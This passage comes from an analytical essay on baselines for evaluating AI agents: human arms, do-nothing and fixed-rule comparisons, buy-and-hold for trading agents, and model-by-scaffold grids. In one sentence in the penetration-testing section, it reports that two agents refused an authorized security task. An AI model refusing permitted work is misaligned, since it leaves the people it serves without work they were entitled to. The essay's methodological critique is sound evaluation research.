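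Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 and o3-mini averaged $906.86, while the other seven models averaged less than the person. Even Sonnet sold nothing in one run. The human result shows that a newcomer could make money with those instructions and tools.

The human baseline is much less useful for ranking. The person stopped after five hours, whereas the models could continue for 2,000 messages unless they went bankrupt, so the runs covered different numbers of days. On average, o3-mini kept selling until day 86. Its average gain of $407 is therefore at most $4.73 a day, compared with $5.14 for the person. This means o3-mini ranks ahead of the person by final net worth but behind by daily gain.

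Backlund and Petersson expect people's results to vary much less than the models', partly because the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely in any number of attempts. This seems plausible, but a single run is almost no evidence for it. At the usual 95% confidence level, one run without a bankruptcy is compatible with a bankruptcy rate of up to 95%. Five such runs would lower the limit to 45%.

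The human figure for the second version of the benchmark has even less support. Epoch AI reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 in a year. A person who had to discover that strategy during the year might earn far less, so the estimate is more useful as a target than as a baseline.

### Security professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, had a much stronger human baseline. Ten professionals and several agents looked for security flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. People and agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine. Both were scored on how serious each flaw was and how much technical skill it required.

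The team also built its own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor hands tasks to helper agents and a separate module checks their reports. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers and a mixture of five models as supervisors.

| Place | Participant | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A professional | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with mixed models | 95.2 |
| 3–6 | Four professionals | 90.0 to 65.0 |
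| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 |
| 8–10 | Three professionals | 53.0 to 39.0 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 38.6 |
| 12–13 | Two professionals | 26.4 and 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 19.4 |

Three more agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early. The human arm rules out a secure network as the explanation, because all ten people found at least one critical flaw.

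The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. This is good evidence that it performed at their level in 2025, but weaker evidence that it was better than a typical professional. If each version were exactly as good as a professional picked at random from the population this group came from, at least one of the two would still beat nine or more of the ten people about 32% of the time. The margin over third place was only 5.2 points, less than the eight points a single critical flaw earns for severity alone. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for adequately powered statistical tests.

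The researchers scored ARTEMIS on its first ten hours, to match the roughly ten hours they asked of each person. But ARTEMIS ran an average of 2.8 helpers at a time, so its ten hours may have included about 28 hours of helper work. The winning professional also had an advantage, having studied the network from outside before the official start.

The abstract mentions both second place and a cost of $18 an hour, but the version of the agent that cost $18, which used GPT-5, came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that an average American penetration tester earns. That is less than the study's own participants received, which was $2,000 each, or $200 an hour for ten hours. Neither agent figure includes the wages of the researcher who watched the agents throughout.

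False reports also create work, because someone has to investigate each one, but the scoring formula doesn't deduct points for them. Based on the published percentages, about two of the professionals' 71 reports were invalid, compared with seven of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS.

The study also compared scaffolds. GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS, 38.6 with Codex and 19.4 with CyAgent. Lin and colleagues reasonably attribute these gaps to the scaffold, though each score comes from a single run. On Cybench, a set of short security puzzles, GPT-5 succeeded on 48.6% of tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, and the team attributes the difference to chance. Scaffolding may matter more on longer tasks. In the first comparison, Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours.

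The team attributes the gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS to the strength of the models. This explanation is less certain, because using a mixture of supervisors is also a choice about the scaffold. A version with Claude Sonnet 4 in every role would have been a cleaner comparison with the GPT-5 version.

The human arm was perhaps most useful for deciding what to investigate next. Eight of the ten people found a serious flaw through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS struggled to use, but both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw on an old server whose pages would not load in the professionals' browsers. The team then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint, which suggests it had more trouble noticing promising leads than following them up.

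The network's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked, so the results do not show how people or agents would fare against active defenders. The staff also patched the flaws participants reported. If they patched any before the last participant had finished, later participants had fewer left to find, so the order of testing affected the scores.

### Job interviews by people and by AI

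Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, avoided most of these problems through random assignment. Between March and June 2025, a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines assigned 67,056 applications at random to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and disclosed at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

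| Share of all applications | Human interviewer (13,557) | AI interviewer (40,103) |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

All three differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance (p < 0.001), but small enough that a modest experiment would have missed them. By the formula used earlier for CRUX #1, an experiment would need about 12,400 applications in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in offers.

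This study has the cleanest human arm in this area. People and AI did the same job at the same time, with applicants who differed only by chance. Applicants who refused to talk to an AI still counted in its arm, which matters because 5% of the AI's interviews ended that way. Interference between applicants was probably small, because recruiters judged each one against a quality bar instead of filling a fixed number of places. Only 15% of the firm's recruiters had predicted the result, a higher offer rate with AI, and 36% had predicted a lower rate.

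The third arm shows why random assignment was necessary. Given a choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, but these applicants scored lower on the firm's language and analytical tests than those who picked a person. If the firm had offered both and compared the results, the AI would have interviewed weaker applicants.

The reason the AI did better is harder to establish. Jabarian and Henkel favour the explanation that it collected more useful information. Their transcripts support this, with AI interviews covering 6.8 topics on average and human interviews 5.5. But the two arms also differed in other ways. AI interviews happened sooner, which may have helped the firm reach applicants before its competitors did. About a quarter of applicants came to a recruitment site, where the human interviews were face to face and the AI interviews were by phone.

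The recruiters' role also differed. They made decisions about applicants they had interviewed themselves, but after an AI interview they judged from a recording and knew that an AI had conducted it. Some recruiters may be more generous when they judge from a recording. The firm could test this by having a second recruiter make the decision for a random half of the human interviews.

Generosity alone seems unlikely to explain the result, however. If recruiters had only lowered their standards, the extra hires should have done worse. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60.1% from the AI arm were still employed after a month, compared with 56.5% from the human arm. These groups are no longer random samples, so the comparison supports this reading but doesn't prove it. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report, in a later version, that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

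Which of these explanations is right hardly matters to the firm, since it would get the speed and the interviewing together. The result may not carry over to other jobs. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian thinks current voice AI is probably best suited to structured roles with many applicants.

### Unpublished research as a standard

Some tasks take people months, and few researchers could afford to hire people to do them as a baseline. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead used work that people had already done. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished conference submission and asked its authors to grade the agent's answer as they would a submission. The great advantage of this method is that the agent cannot find the answer online.

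The experiment used two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed from what a model expects. Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, had six days for each, with $3,000 in model credits and additional credits for computing. The agents handled nearly all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, abandoned the ambitious ideas within hours, and wrote papers about negative results. The authors scored the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

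The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing than the agents, so these scores do not show that people would have done better with the same resources. Their work set a standard for the agents, but an equal-budget comparison would need researchers who were new to the question and had six days and the same credits. Those researchers' papers might have been rejected too.

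Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the budget was the problem. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent, and the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments. This is good reason to think more money would not have made these agents succeed. It is weaker evidence about how hard the task was, because people in a hurry also choose bad experiments.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. Someone who has spent months on one approach may undervalue another. But some signs of poor quality don't depend on the graders. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that it might have rejected everything.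 Running it on the human-written papers would be a simple check. A better one would be to have outside experts grade both sets of papers without knowing who wrote them.

OpenClaw might have limited the model's performance, so the team repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the model's native scaffold, under the same limits on time and model spending. The new run also had underpowered experiments, no original contribution and badly formatted figures, so the failure was not limited to one pairing of model and scaffold.

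But the model and the scaffold changed together, as they did between the two phases of Project Vend, so the cause of any differences in the results is unclear. We can't tell from the rerun what Opus would have done in a better scaffold, and two-thirds of the collaborators the team surveyed thought scaffold limitations might explain a failed run. Opus spent only about 40% of its credits on this question, while GPT-5.6 Sol used all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol tends to spend more, but its setup also included a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget remaining, which would tend to increase almost any model's spending. Running Opus in a similar loop would help to tell these explanations apart.

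### Whether a human arm is worth the trouble

The usual objection to human baselines is that they are expensive and slow. Lin and colleagues paid ten participants a total of $20,000 for about ten hours each, and a month of shopkeeping would cost far more per person. Each repeat also needs a new person, because a person's second attempt benefits from the first, while an agent can start again with a blank memory.

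The expense of human baselines can affect which tasks researchers choose. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR as saying that very few of its tasks punish single mistakes, partly because this makes human baselines cheaper to collect. In open-world tasks, one mistake in the last hour can often ruin a day's work, so researchers have to pay for many failed attempts.

Another objection is that a person working through an agent's interface is in an unnatural situation. Professionals lose their usual tools and habits, which the agent never had. This seriously weakens claims that an agent is better or worse than a professional at the job. It matters much less when the experimenter is testing whether the task is possible under the agent's conditions.

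Answering that question also takes very few people, because one success settles it. If a competent person would succeed 70% of the time, three people would all fail only about 3% of the time (0.3³), so three failures would be a good reason to inspect the task before blaming the agent. At the rate Lin's team paid, hiring three people for a ten-hour task would cost $6,000, and the experimenter could stop after the first success.

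For Andon FM, three people could each have run a new station for a month with $20 and the agents' original tools. If all three had found sponsors, Andon Labs would have had less reason to blame those tools for the agents' poor sales. If none had, replacing the models would probably not have improved sales.

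## Simple rules and no agent as baselines

A human arm can show that a task was possible, but not whether it needed a shopkeeper. Suppose the invented shop makes its $400 a month with the new model and the new scaffold, and that a machine with fixed prices and an automatic reorder rule would have made $300 from the same customers in the same month. The agent then added $100 to the profit. An arm with no agent, or with only a rule, would show this, and it costs little because there are no wages or model calls to pay for.

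### When doing nothing scores well

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returned an empty response to every request. This agent passed 38% of the tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

Some of the simulated customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the booking database unchanged. Because the benchmark checks the database, an agent that returns empty responses also passes these tasks, even if it has never read the rules. Empty responses passed only 6% of the retail tasks, so experimenters need to measure the do-nothing score separately for each set of tasks.

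Several real agents have scored below the 38% that an agent gets by doing nothing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that, on 50 airline tasks, GPT-5 scored 30%, o3 20% and GPT-4.1 16%. These models are probably not worse than nothing at customer service, but an agent that tries to help will sometimes break a rule, which an idle agent never does.

The high scores are also hard to interpret. If the idle agent faced the same 50 tasks, it passed 19 and the other 31 required some action. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, or 27 tasks. It may have passed all 19 of the first group and only 8 of the other 31, or it may have passed as many as 27 of the 31. Reporting the two groups separately would show how many of the tasks that required action it passed.

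Inaction can be hard to beat in live settings too. Claudius's shop lost money in spring 2025, so an agent that did nothing would have finished ahead. In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models bet on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcome of future events. Seventeen lost money over 50 trading days, and the average return was −22%, while idle cash would have returned zero. However, the 17 losses are closer to one bad result than to 17 independent ones, because all 21 models bet on the same ten questions at the same time and a few surprising events could have caused most of the losses.

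### Buying and holding

Holding cash is too easy a baseline for trading in shares, because share prices usually rise. The usual baseline is to buy shares at the start and hold them to the end. The baseline matters more now that agents trade with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) notes that most evaluations rank agents by profit over hours or days.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, agents A and B pick shares at random and differ only in how much they keep in cash, which earns nothing. Agent C invests much less, but its shares beat the market by five percentage points.

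| | Share of money invested | Return if the market rises 10% | Return if the market falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | +9.0% | −9.0% |
| Agent B | 60% | +6.0% | −6.0% |
| Agent C | 30% | +4.5% | −1.5% |
| Buy and hold | 100% | +10.0% | −10.0% |

In the rising market every agent makes money, and the only skilled one comes last. In the falling market all three beat buying and holding, including the two that pick at random. A better measure subtracts what the same amount of market exposure would have earned:

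selection = return − (share invested × market return)

This gives zero for A and B in both markets, and 1.5 points for C in both.

Some live tests leave out the buy-and-hold baseline. All 21 models that Yu and colleagues tested made money on US shares between August and October 2025, with gains of 1.78% to 6.25%, but the results table has no row for holding those shares. Yu and colleagues did check whether the agents were trading at random, by recalculating returns as if each decision had taken effect some days late. The delay lowered returns by about 2% on Polymarket, but a two-day delay slightly improved returns on shares, which suggests that the agents' daily decisions about shares added very little.

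Qian and colleagues did include the arm. They ran four agent designs with five models each, live, in August and September 2025:

| Asset | Buy and hold | Best agent | Agents that beat holding, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.88% | +40.83% | 0 |
| BioMarin | −6.89% | +23.70% | 16 |
| Bitcoin | +0.66% | +5.02% | 2 |
| Ether | +18.56% | +39.66% | 5 |

They conclude that agents consistently outperform buying and holding, but their own figures don't support this. Agents beat holding in 23 of 80 cases, and 16 of those were on the one asset that fell. Ten of the 23 also came from a single design that earned exactly the same return with all five models. (The best Tesla agent did have somewhat smoother returns than the share itself, which some investors would accept in exchange for a lower profit.)

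The evidence in Chen, Yao and colleagues' *StockBench* (2025) is more favourable to the agents. Thirteen models traded shares in 20 large US companies in a replay of March to June 2025. Holding equal amounts of all 20 over that period returned 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models had higher returns, by up to 2.1 percentage points, although the abstract describes most models as struggling to beat this baseline. The replay left out trading costs, which would have reduced those leads. Each model had three runs, all over the same four months.

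In two other periods, all of Chen and colleagues' agents trailed the passive portfolio when the market fell and beat it when the market rose. Holding spare cash would produce the opposite pattern. Perhaps the agents favoured volatile shares, although that fits poorly with their smaller peak-to-trough losses in the main test.

### How much was market exposure

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, has the most thorough comparison so far. Six small and mid-size models traded 56 large US companies in replays of a rising market, a falling one and a crash with a rebound. Two passive portfolios and five textbook trading rules went through the same periods. These are the returns when the replay hid company names and dates from the models:

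| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six models' averages | −0.6% to +8.1% | −8.4% to +1.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% |
| US market fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 shares | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

The agents kept about 57% of their money in shares in 2026. By the formula above, that much exposure to the market fund would have earned 6.9%, but the agents averaged about 5.5%. In 2022 they held about 44% in shares. The formula gives a loss of 8.2% for that exposure, but they lost only about 4%.

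The agents appeared skilled at choosing shares in 2022 because they held relatively few shares in growth companies, which fell especially far that year. Wang therefore used a fuller version of the formula that also subtracts the returns from favouring small companies, growth companies or shares that had recently done well. With this version, none of the 91 runs in the study had a statistically significant return from selection.

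A single run is a weak test, because its selection return would have to be about 14% a year to stand out from chance. The average over all runs, which is better evidence, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. Wang also replaced each share an agent traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, where no skill would give the 50th. This random baseline is a useful addition to buying and holding because it keeps the agent's timing and choice of sectors and tests only the choice of company.

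The trend-following rule beat every model's average in 2026 and 2020, but it was the best of five rules, so part of its lead may be luck. The other four returned between −6.5% and +4.9% in 2026, and four of the six models averaged more than any of them. Experimenters should name the rule before the run starts. Holding these shares also looks better in the 2020 figures than it should, because Wang's list consists of companies that are large today.

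Beating the index isn't proof of skill either. Klement (2026) reports in *AI cannot pick stocks* that Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3% on Chinese shares over just over two years, while the index returned 36.9%. The study behind those figures, *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), warns that an agent can beat the index by holding whatever style of share is doing well at the time. According to Wang, the study found that most of its agents' returns came from the market and from share styles.

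Replays of older periods can also favor agents over fixed rules, because an agent may remember from its training data what happened. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports that eight of the bank's agents beat both a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds and the bank's own rules-based model. Those are good baselines, but the agents may have had this advantage over them. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 2022, without giving it any data, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. The correlation fell to 0.25 for periods after the model's training data ended.

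### Retrying, and matching the spending

For tasks that a computer can check, the natural simple rule is to try again. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared elaborate coding agents with plain retries on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The retry arm called GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when the code passed the example tests that came with the problem. A variant called "warming" also raised the randomness of the model's output over successive attempts.

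| Method, all with GPT-4 | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB, which debugs the code step by step | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion, which has the model comment on its errors | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS, which searches through alternative solutions | 88.0% | $134.50 |

The warming baseline matched the best agent for less than half the cost. The models are old now. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that planning and debugging might help on harder problems. But developers had been crediting those techniques with gains that simple retries could also produce.

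Extra attempts alone can raise the success rate substantially. If one attempt succeeds 30% of the time and a test reliably detects success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), a gain of 67 percentage points without any planning.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares simple baselines, at equal spending, with systems that search for programs by having a model repeatedly improve earlier ones. One such system, ShinkaEvolve, has tens of settings. The simplest baseline asks a model for many programs independently and keeps the best. A second baseline asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, and asks for another batch. With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the batch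 method did so on six.

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the count could easily change by one or two if the runs were repeated. Still, such a complicated system should win clearly if its complexity helps. Simple methods also did well when the limit was time rather than money. With 24 hours for each of ten machine-learning competitions, the batch method beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six.

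A comparison with equal budgets is still unfair if one method gets better instructions. When packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached the best known result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them. Gideoni and colleagues therefore gave all methods the same prompts, with few hints. They also rewrote one of the nine problems so that programs could search a wider range of solutions. This improved every method's result by more than any method had gained by searching the original version.

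Retries are less useful in open settings, since few steps have a reliable test and many can't be undone. A shop can resubmit a rejected order form, but it can't take back 40 tungsten cubes sold below cost. Budgets are also hard to match, because a fixed price list doesn't use model calls. The experimenter can instead count the agent's calls as an expense. If they cost $150 a month, the invented shop's profit falls from $400 to $250, which is less than the machine's $300.

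### Rules for a shop, a fundraiser and a forecaster

Project Vend could have added an arm run by a simple rule for very little money. The rule might price everything at 1.5 times its purchase cost, never give discounts, and reorder two weeks' supply whenever less than one week's remains. This would have avoided the loss on the metal cubes. The operator would have to choose the products, perhaps by copying the agent's list at the start, and the same people would restock both machines. The rule could run at a distant site or in randomly chosen weeks, with the same precautions about leftover stock and customers' memories as a comparison of two models.

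For a fundraiser like the AI Village's, the no-agent baseline is a static donation page. The organisers would publish the page, announce it once from the same accounts, and leave it alone for the month. Some viewers give because they like the idea of agents raising money, so both pages should describe the project in the same words. The difference in donations would then mostly reflect the agents' month of work. A visitor who sees both pages could give on either, so the organisers should randomly assign each visitor to one page and keep them there. This tests what the agents do with visitors who have already arrived. To also test the agents' ability to attract visitors, the organisers would need separate fundraisers, ideally for similar charities and with different mailing lists.

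A harsher baseline would be to donate the agents' model budget directly to the charity. If the model calls cost more than the $510 that the 2026 agents raised, the charity would have received more from that donation than from the fundraiser.

For a forecasting agent, a simple baseline is to copy the market price. When a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 80 cents, the baseline forecast is 80%. The experimenter records the price when the agent makes its forecast, then scores both by squared error. If the agent forecasts 90% and the event happens, the agent's error is 0.01 and the market's is 0.04. One question proves nothing, but the average difference over a few hundred shows what the agent adds to information that anyone can look up. Without this baseline, an excellent score could just mean that the questions were easy or that the agent repeated the market price.

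### When a rule is the wrong comparison

A fixed rule might well have made more money than Claudius, but it could not have found a supplier for company-branded stress balls, answered a complaint or opened a branch in London. Anthropic wanted to know whether an agent could handle the whole job, and a vending machine does only one of the tasks, so its profit is a poor standard for this test.

The rule also contains a person's knowledge. Someone who understood shops chose the markup and the reorder point, while the agent had to work them out. Similarly, a programmer could write a script for CRUX #1 that fills in Apple's forms for one app. The script would be cheaper and more reliable than the agent, but it wouldn't work for a different job.

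A fairer comparison would include the work of writing and changing the rule. Suppose an experimenter sets ten different tasks, and a programmer needs five hours to write a script for each. The experimenter would then compare those 50 hours of skilled work with the time people spend setting up and helping the agent. The experimenter could also change something halfway through, such as closing the main supplier, and record how long each arm takes to recover.

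An organiser who claims that an agent made a shop profitable should still compare the shop's profit with the profit under a fixed price list. This is a fair test of the claim, even if a price list can do little else.

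## Running every model under every scaffold

A baseline can show that an agent was worth having, but it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. An owner choosing between a better model and a better scaffold needs to know both. A factorial grid can measure them if every pairing of model and scaffold gets the same tasks and limits. Researchers ran several such grids in 2025 and 2026, and their results seem to contradict one another. The scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation in scores in one grid and 12% in another.

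### Splitting up the variation

Suppose that each pairing of a model *m* with a scaffold *s* has several runs, numbered *r*. *MedicalHarness*, which applies a grid to medical tasks, treats each run's score as a sum:

score(*m*, *s*, *r*) = overall average + model effect(*m*) + scaffold effect(*s*) + interaction(*m*, *s*) + luck(*m*, *s*, *r*)

The model effect is the model's average over all scaffolds and runs, minus the overall average. The scaffold effect is the scaffold's average over all models and runs, minus the overall average. The interaction is a pairing's average minus the sum of the overall average, the model effect and the scaffold effect. Luck is the difference between one run's result and its pairing's average.

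To get percentages, the experimenter squares each effect and adds the squares over all runs. If every pairing has the same number of runs, the four sums together equal the total variation in scores.

Squaring makes small effects look even smaller. In the invented shop, the interaction accounted for $250 of a $600 gain, but this method attributes only 8% of the variation to it, compared with 54% to the scaffold and 38% to the model.

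### Similar models in very different scaffolds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks. They tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. Their minimal scaffold keeps the agent's whole history, never retries a failed tool and never checks the work. The improved one summarises old steps, offers fewer tools and retries. The full one adds self-checks, detects when the agent is going in circles and can return to an earlier state. Each pairing ran twice, and these are the average percentages of tasks solved:

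| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

GPT-5.4's score in the full scaffold, for example, splits into 58.1 for the overall average, 0.9 for the model, 5.1 for the scaffold and −0.6 for the interaction between them. Across the nine averages, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%. When the two runs behind each average are analysed separately, chance differences between runs add only about 1%.

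Zhang and colleagues summarise the grid with a different figure: scores vary 7.8 times as much across scaffolds for a given model as across models for a given scaffold. *MedicalHarness* shows that the interaction between model and scaffold contributes to both the numerator and the denominator of this ratio. Removing the interaction raises the ratio to about 30.

The full scaffold used about 25% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than the minimal one, so its better scores did not come from more computation. It cost about 10% more, $78 against $71 for the three models together.

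Zhang and colleagues also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, where a reversal means that two models swap places when the scaffold changes. The count alone is weak evidence of an interaction between model and scaffold, because six reversals would occur 47% of the time if all three models were equally good and chance decided their order under each scaffold.

Three of the six reversals appear in both runs, and in all three, GLM-5.1 overtakes another model with the full scaffold. The other three depend on ties. In the first run, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 both solved 52 tasks with the minimal scaffold, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi both solved 59 with the improved one. In the second run, each pair differed by one task.

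The three repeated reversals are probably real for these 100 tasks, because the scores from each pairing's two runs differed by at most one task. If success on just ten of the tasks had been a matter of chance, with 50% odds on each run, the two scores would have been this close for all nine pairings only about 0.2% of the time.

The reversals may not hold for other tasks, though. In two of the three, the leads are only 2 to 2.5 points in each direction. If exactly one of two models succeeds on 16 tasks in 100, the gap between them will vary with a standard deviation of about four points from one set of 100 tasks to another. The ten-point average gain from the minimal to the full scaffold is much more likely to hold, especially as every model gained at least 8.5 points.

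### Unequal models in finished scaffolds

*MedicalHarness* ran five open-weight models, with 26 billion to 120 billion parameters, in five scaffolds already in use: OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code. Each of the 25 pairings attempted 107 tasks three times, for 8,025 attempts in total.

| Share of the variation | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
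| Finding facts in long records | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Hospital websites | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

*MedicalHarness* attributes about a quarter of the variation to the scaffold by adding together the scaffold effect and the interaction. That is probably too high, because an average of three runs still contains some luck, which the method counts as interaction or as a scaffold effect. A five-by-five grid has 16 independent interaction figures and, with three runs per pairing, 50 independent measurements of luck. Luck alone should therefore add about 18.2% × 16 ÷ 50 = 5.8% to the interaction, roughly half of its 11.9% share. Correcting both the interaction and the scaffold effect for luck lowers their combined share to about 17%.

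The correction matters most for the data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded. Chance alone would be expected to produce 12.7% there, and the table shows 14.1%, so there is little evidence that particular scaffolds suited particular models. Open-world tasks with rare successes will have the same problem.

On the calculations and the long records, the scaffolds differed mainly in how often the agent gave any answer. For the same model, answer rates differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds, while scores on questions the agent answered under every scaffold usually differed by only two to six points. With one model, ZeroClaw reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations. This matters to a shop owner because an agent that never places the order needs a different fix from one that orders the wrong thing.

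### Why the percentages disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds each team tested. Zhang and colleagues chose three models within a point of each other on a coding leaderboard, because their argument is about models of similar ability. They built scaffolds ranging from bare to elaborate. *MedicalHarness* used models of very different ability, one of which scored near zero on two of the four kinds of task. Its scaffolds were all finished products.

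Suppose Zhang and colleagues had included a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the other three under every scaffold. The model's share would rise from 3% to 81%, and the scaffold's would fall from 88% to 18%, although the scaffolds would help as much as before. Leaving out the minimal scaffold instead would raise the interaction's share from 9% to 25%.

On the long-record tasks in *MedicalHarness*, changing the model affects scores more than changing the scaffold when all five models are included, but the scaffold has the larger effect when only the three models in the main table are included.

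*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* gives the scaffold an even smaller role. Across more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, it attributes 41.4% of the explained variation to the models' reasoning ability, measured with separate quizzes, and 1.5% to the scaffold. But its models included GPT-4o, from August 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, while its two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model writes down its actions. One would expect the scaffold's share to be small in such a comparison.

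The paper concludes that improving scaffolds alone cannot fix the agents' poor scientific reasoning, but a comparison of two such similar scaffolds is not enough to support that conclusion. A further experiment supports it somewhat. On the most demanding problems, agents given the opening steps of an earlier successful run did no better, and they improved only when given nearly all of the steps. Neither experiment tested a scaffold that checks conclusions against the evidence.

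How much variation a scaffold explains also depends on whether the analysis uses single outcomes or averages. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyses 60,112 individual pass-or-fail safety outcomes. The model accounts for 1.5% of the variation, the scaffold for 0.5% and their interaction for another 0.5%. These shares are small partly because single outcomes are very noisy. A scaffold that raises the pass rate from 50% to 60% explains only about 1% of the variation in single outcomes, but could explain nearly all the variation in averages over hundreds of tasks. The paper also warns that a small average effect doesn't make scaffolds safe, because the effect differs so much between benchmarks.

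A percentage of variation therefore depends on which models and scaffolds were tested, and should be quoted only with a list of them. Gains in points are easier to use. A developer who reads that the full scaffold solved 8.5 to 13 more tasks in 100 than the minimal one knows what to expect from a similar change, whichever other models were in the grid.

### Ranking models across scaffolds

A leaderboard user often doesn't care about shares and just wants to know which model is best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how far leaderboards can answer that, using 30,859 attempts on 22 benchmarks. Its measure runs from 0, where the ranking is all noise, to 1:

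reliability = *M* ÷ (*M* + *I* ÷ scaffolds + *T* ÷ tasks + *L* ÷ (scaffolds × tasks))

*M* is the variance from consistent differences between models, *I* is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, *T* is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, and *L* is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the *T* and *L* terms, but only adding scaffolds shrinks *I* ÷ scaffolds.

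On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents (a given model in a given scaffold), but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models by themselves. The lowest figure was for Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, where an infinite number of tasks would raise it only to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but it still seems right that someone who wants to rank models should spend extra money on another scaffold before another hundred tasks.

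*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested how much a model's score depends on its scaffold. Starace published the hypotheses before collecting data. Five models each ran in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a simple loop called ReAct, the second had separate planner, actor and rater roles, and the third wrote a plan and then carried it out.

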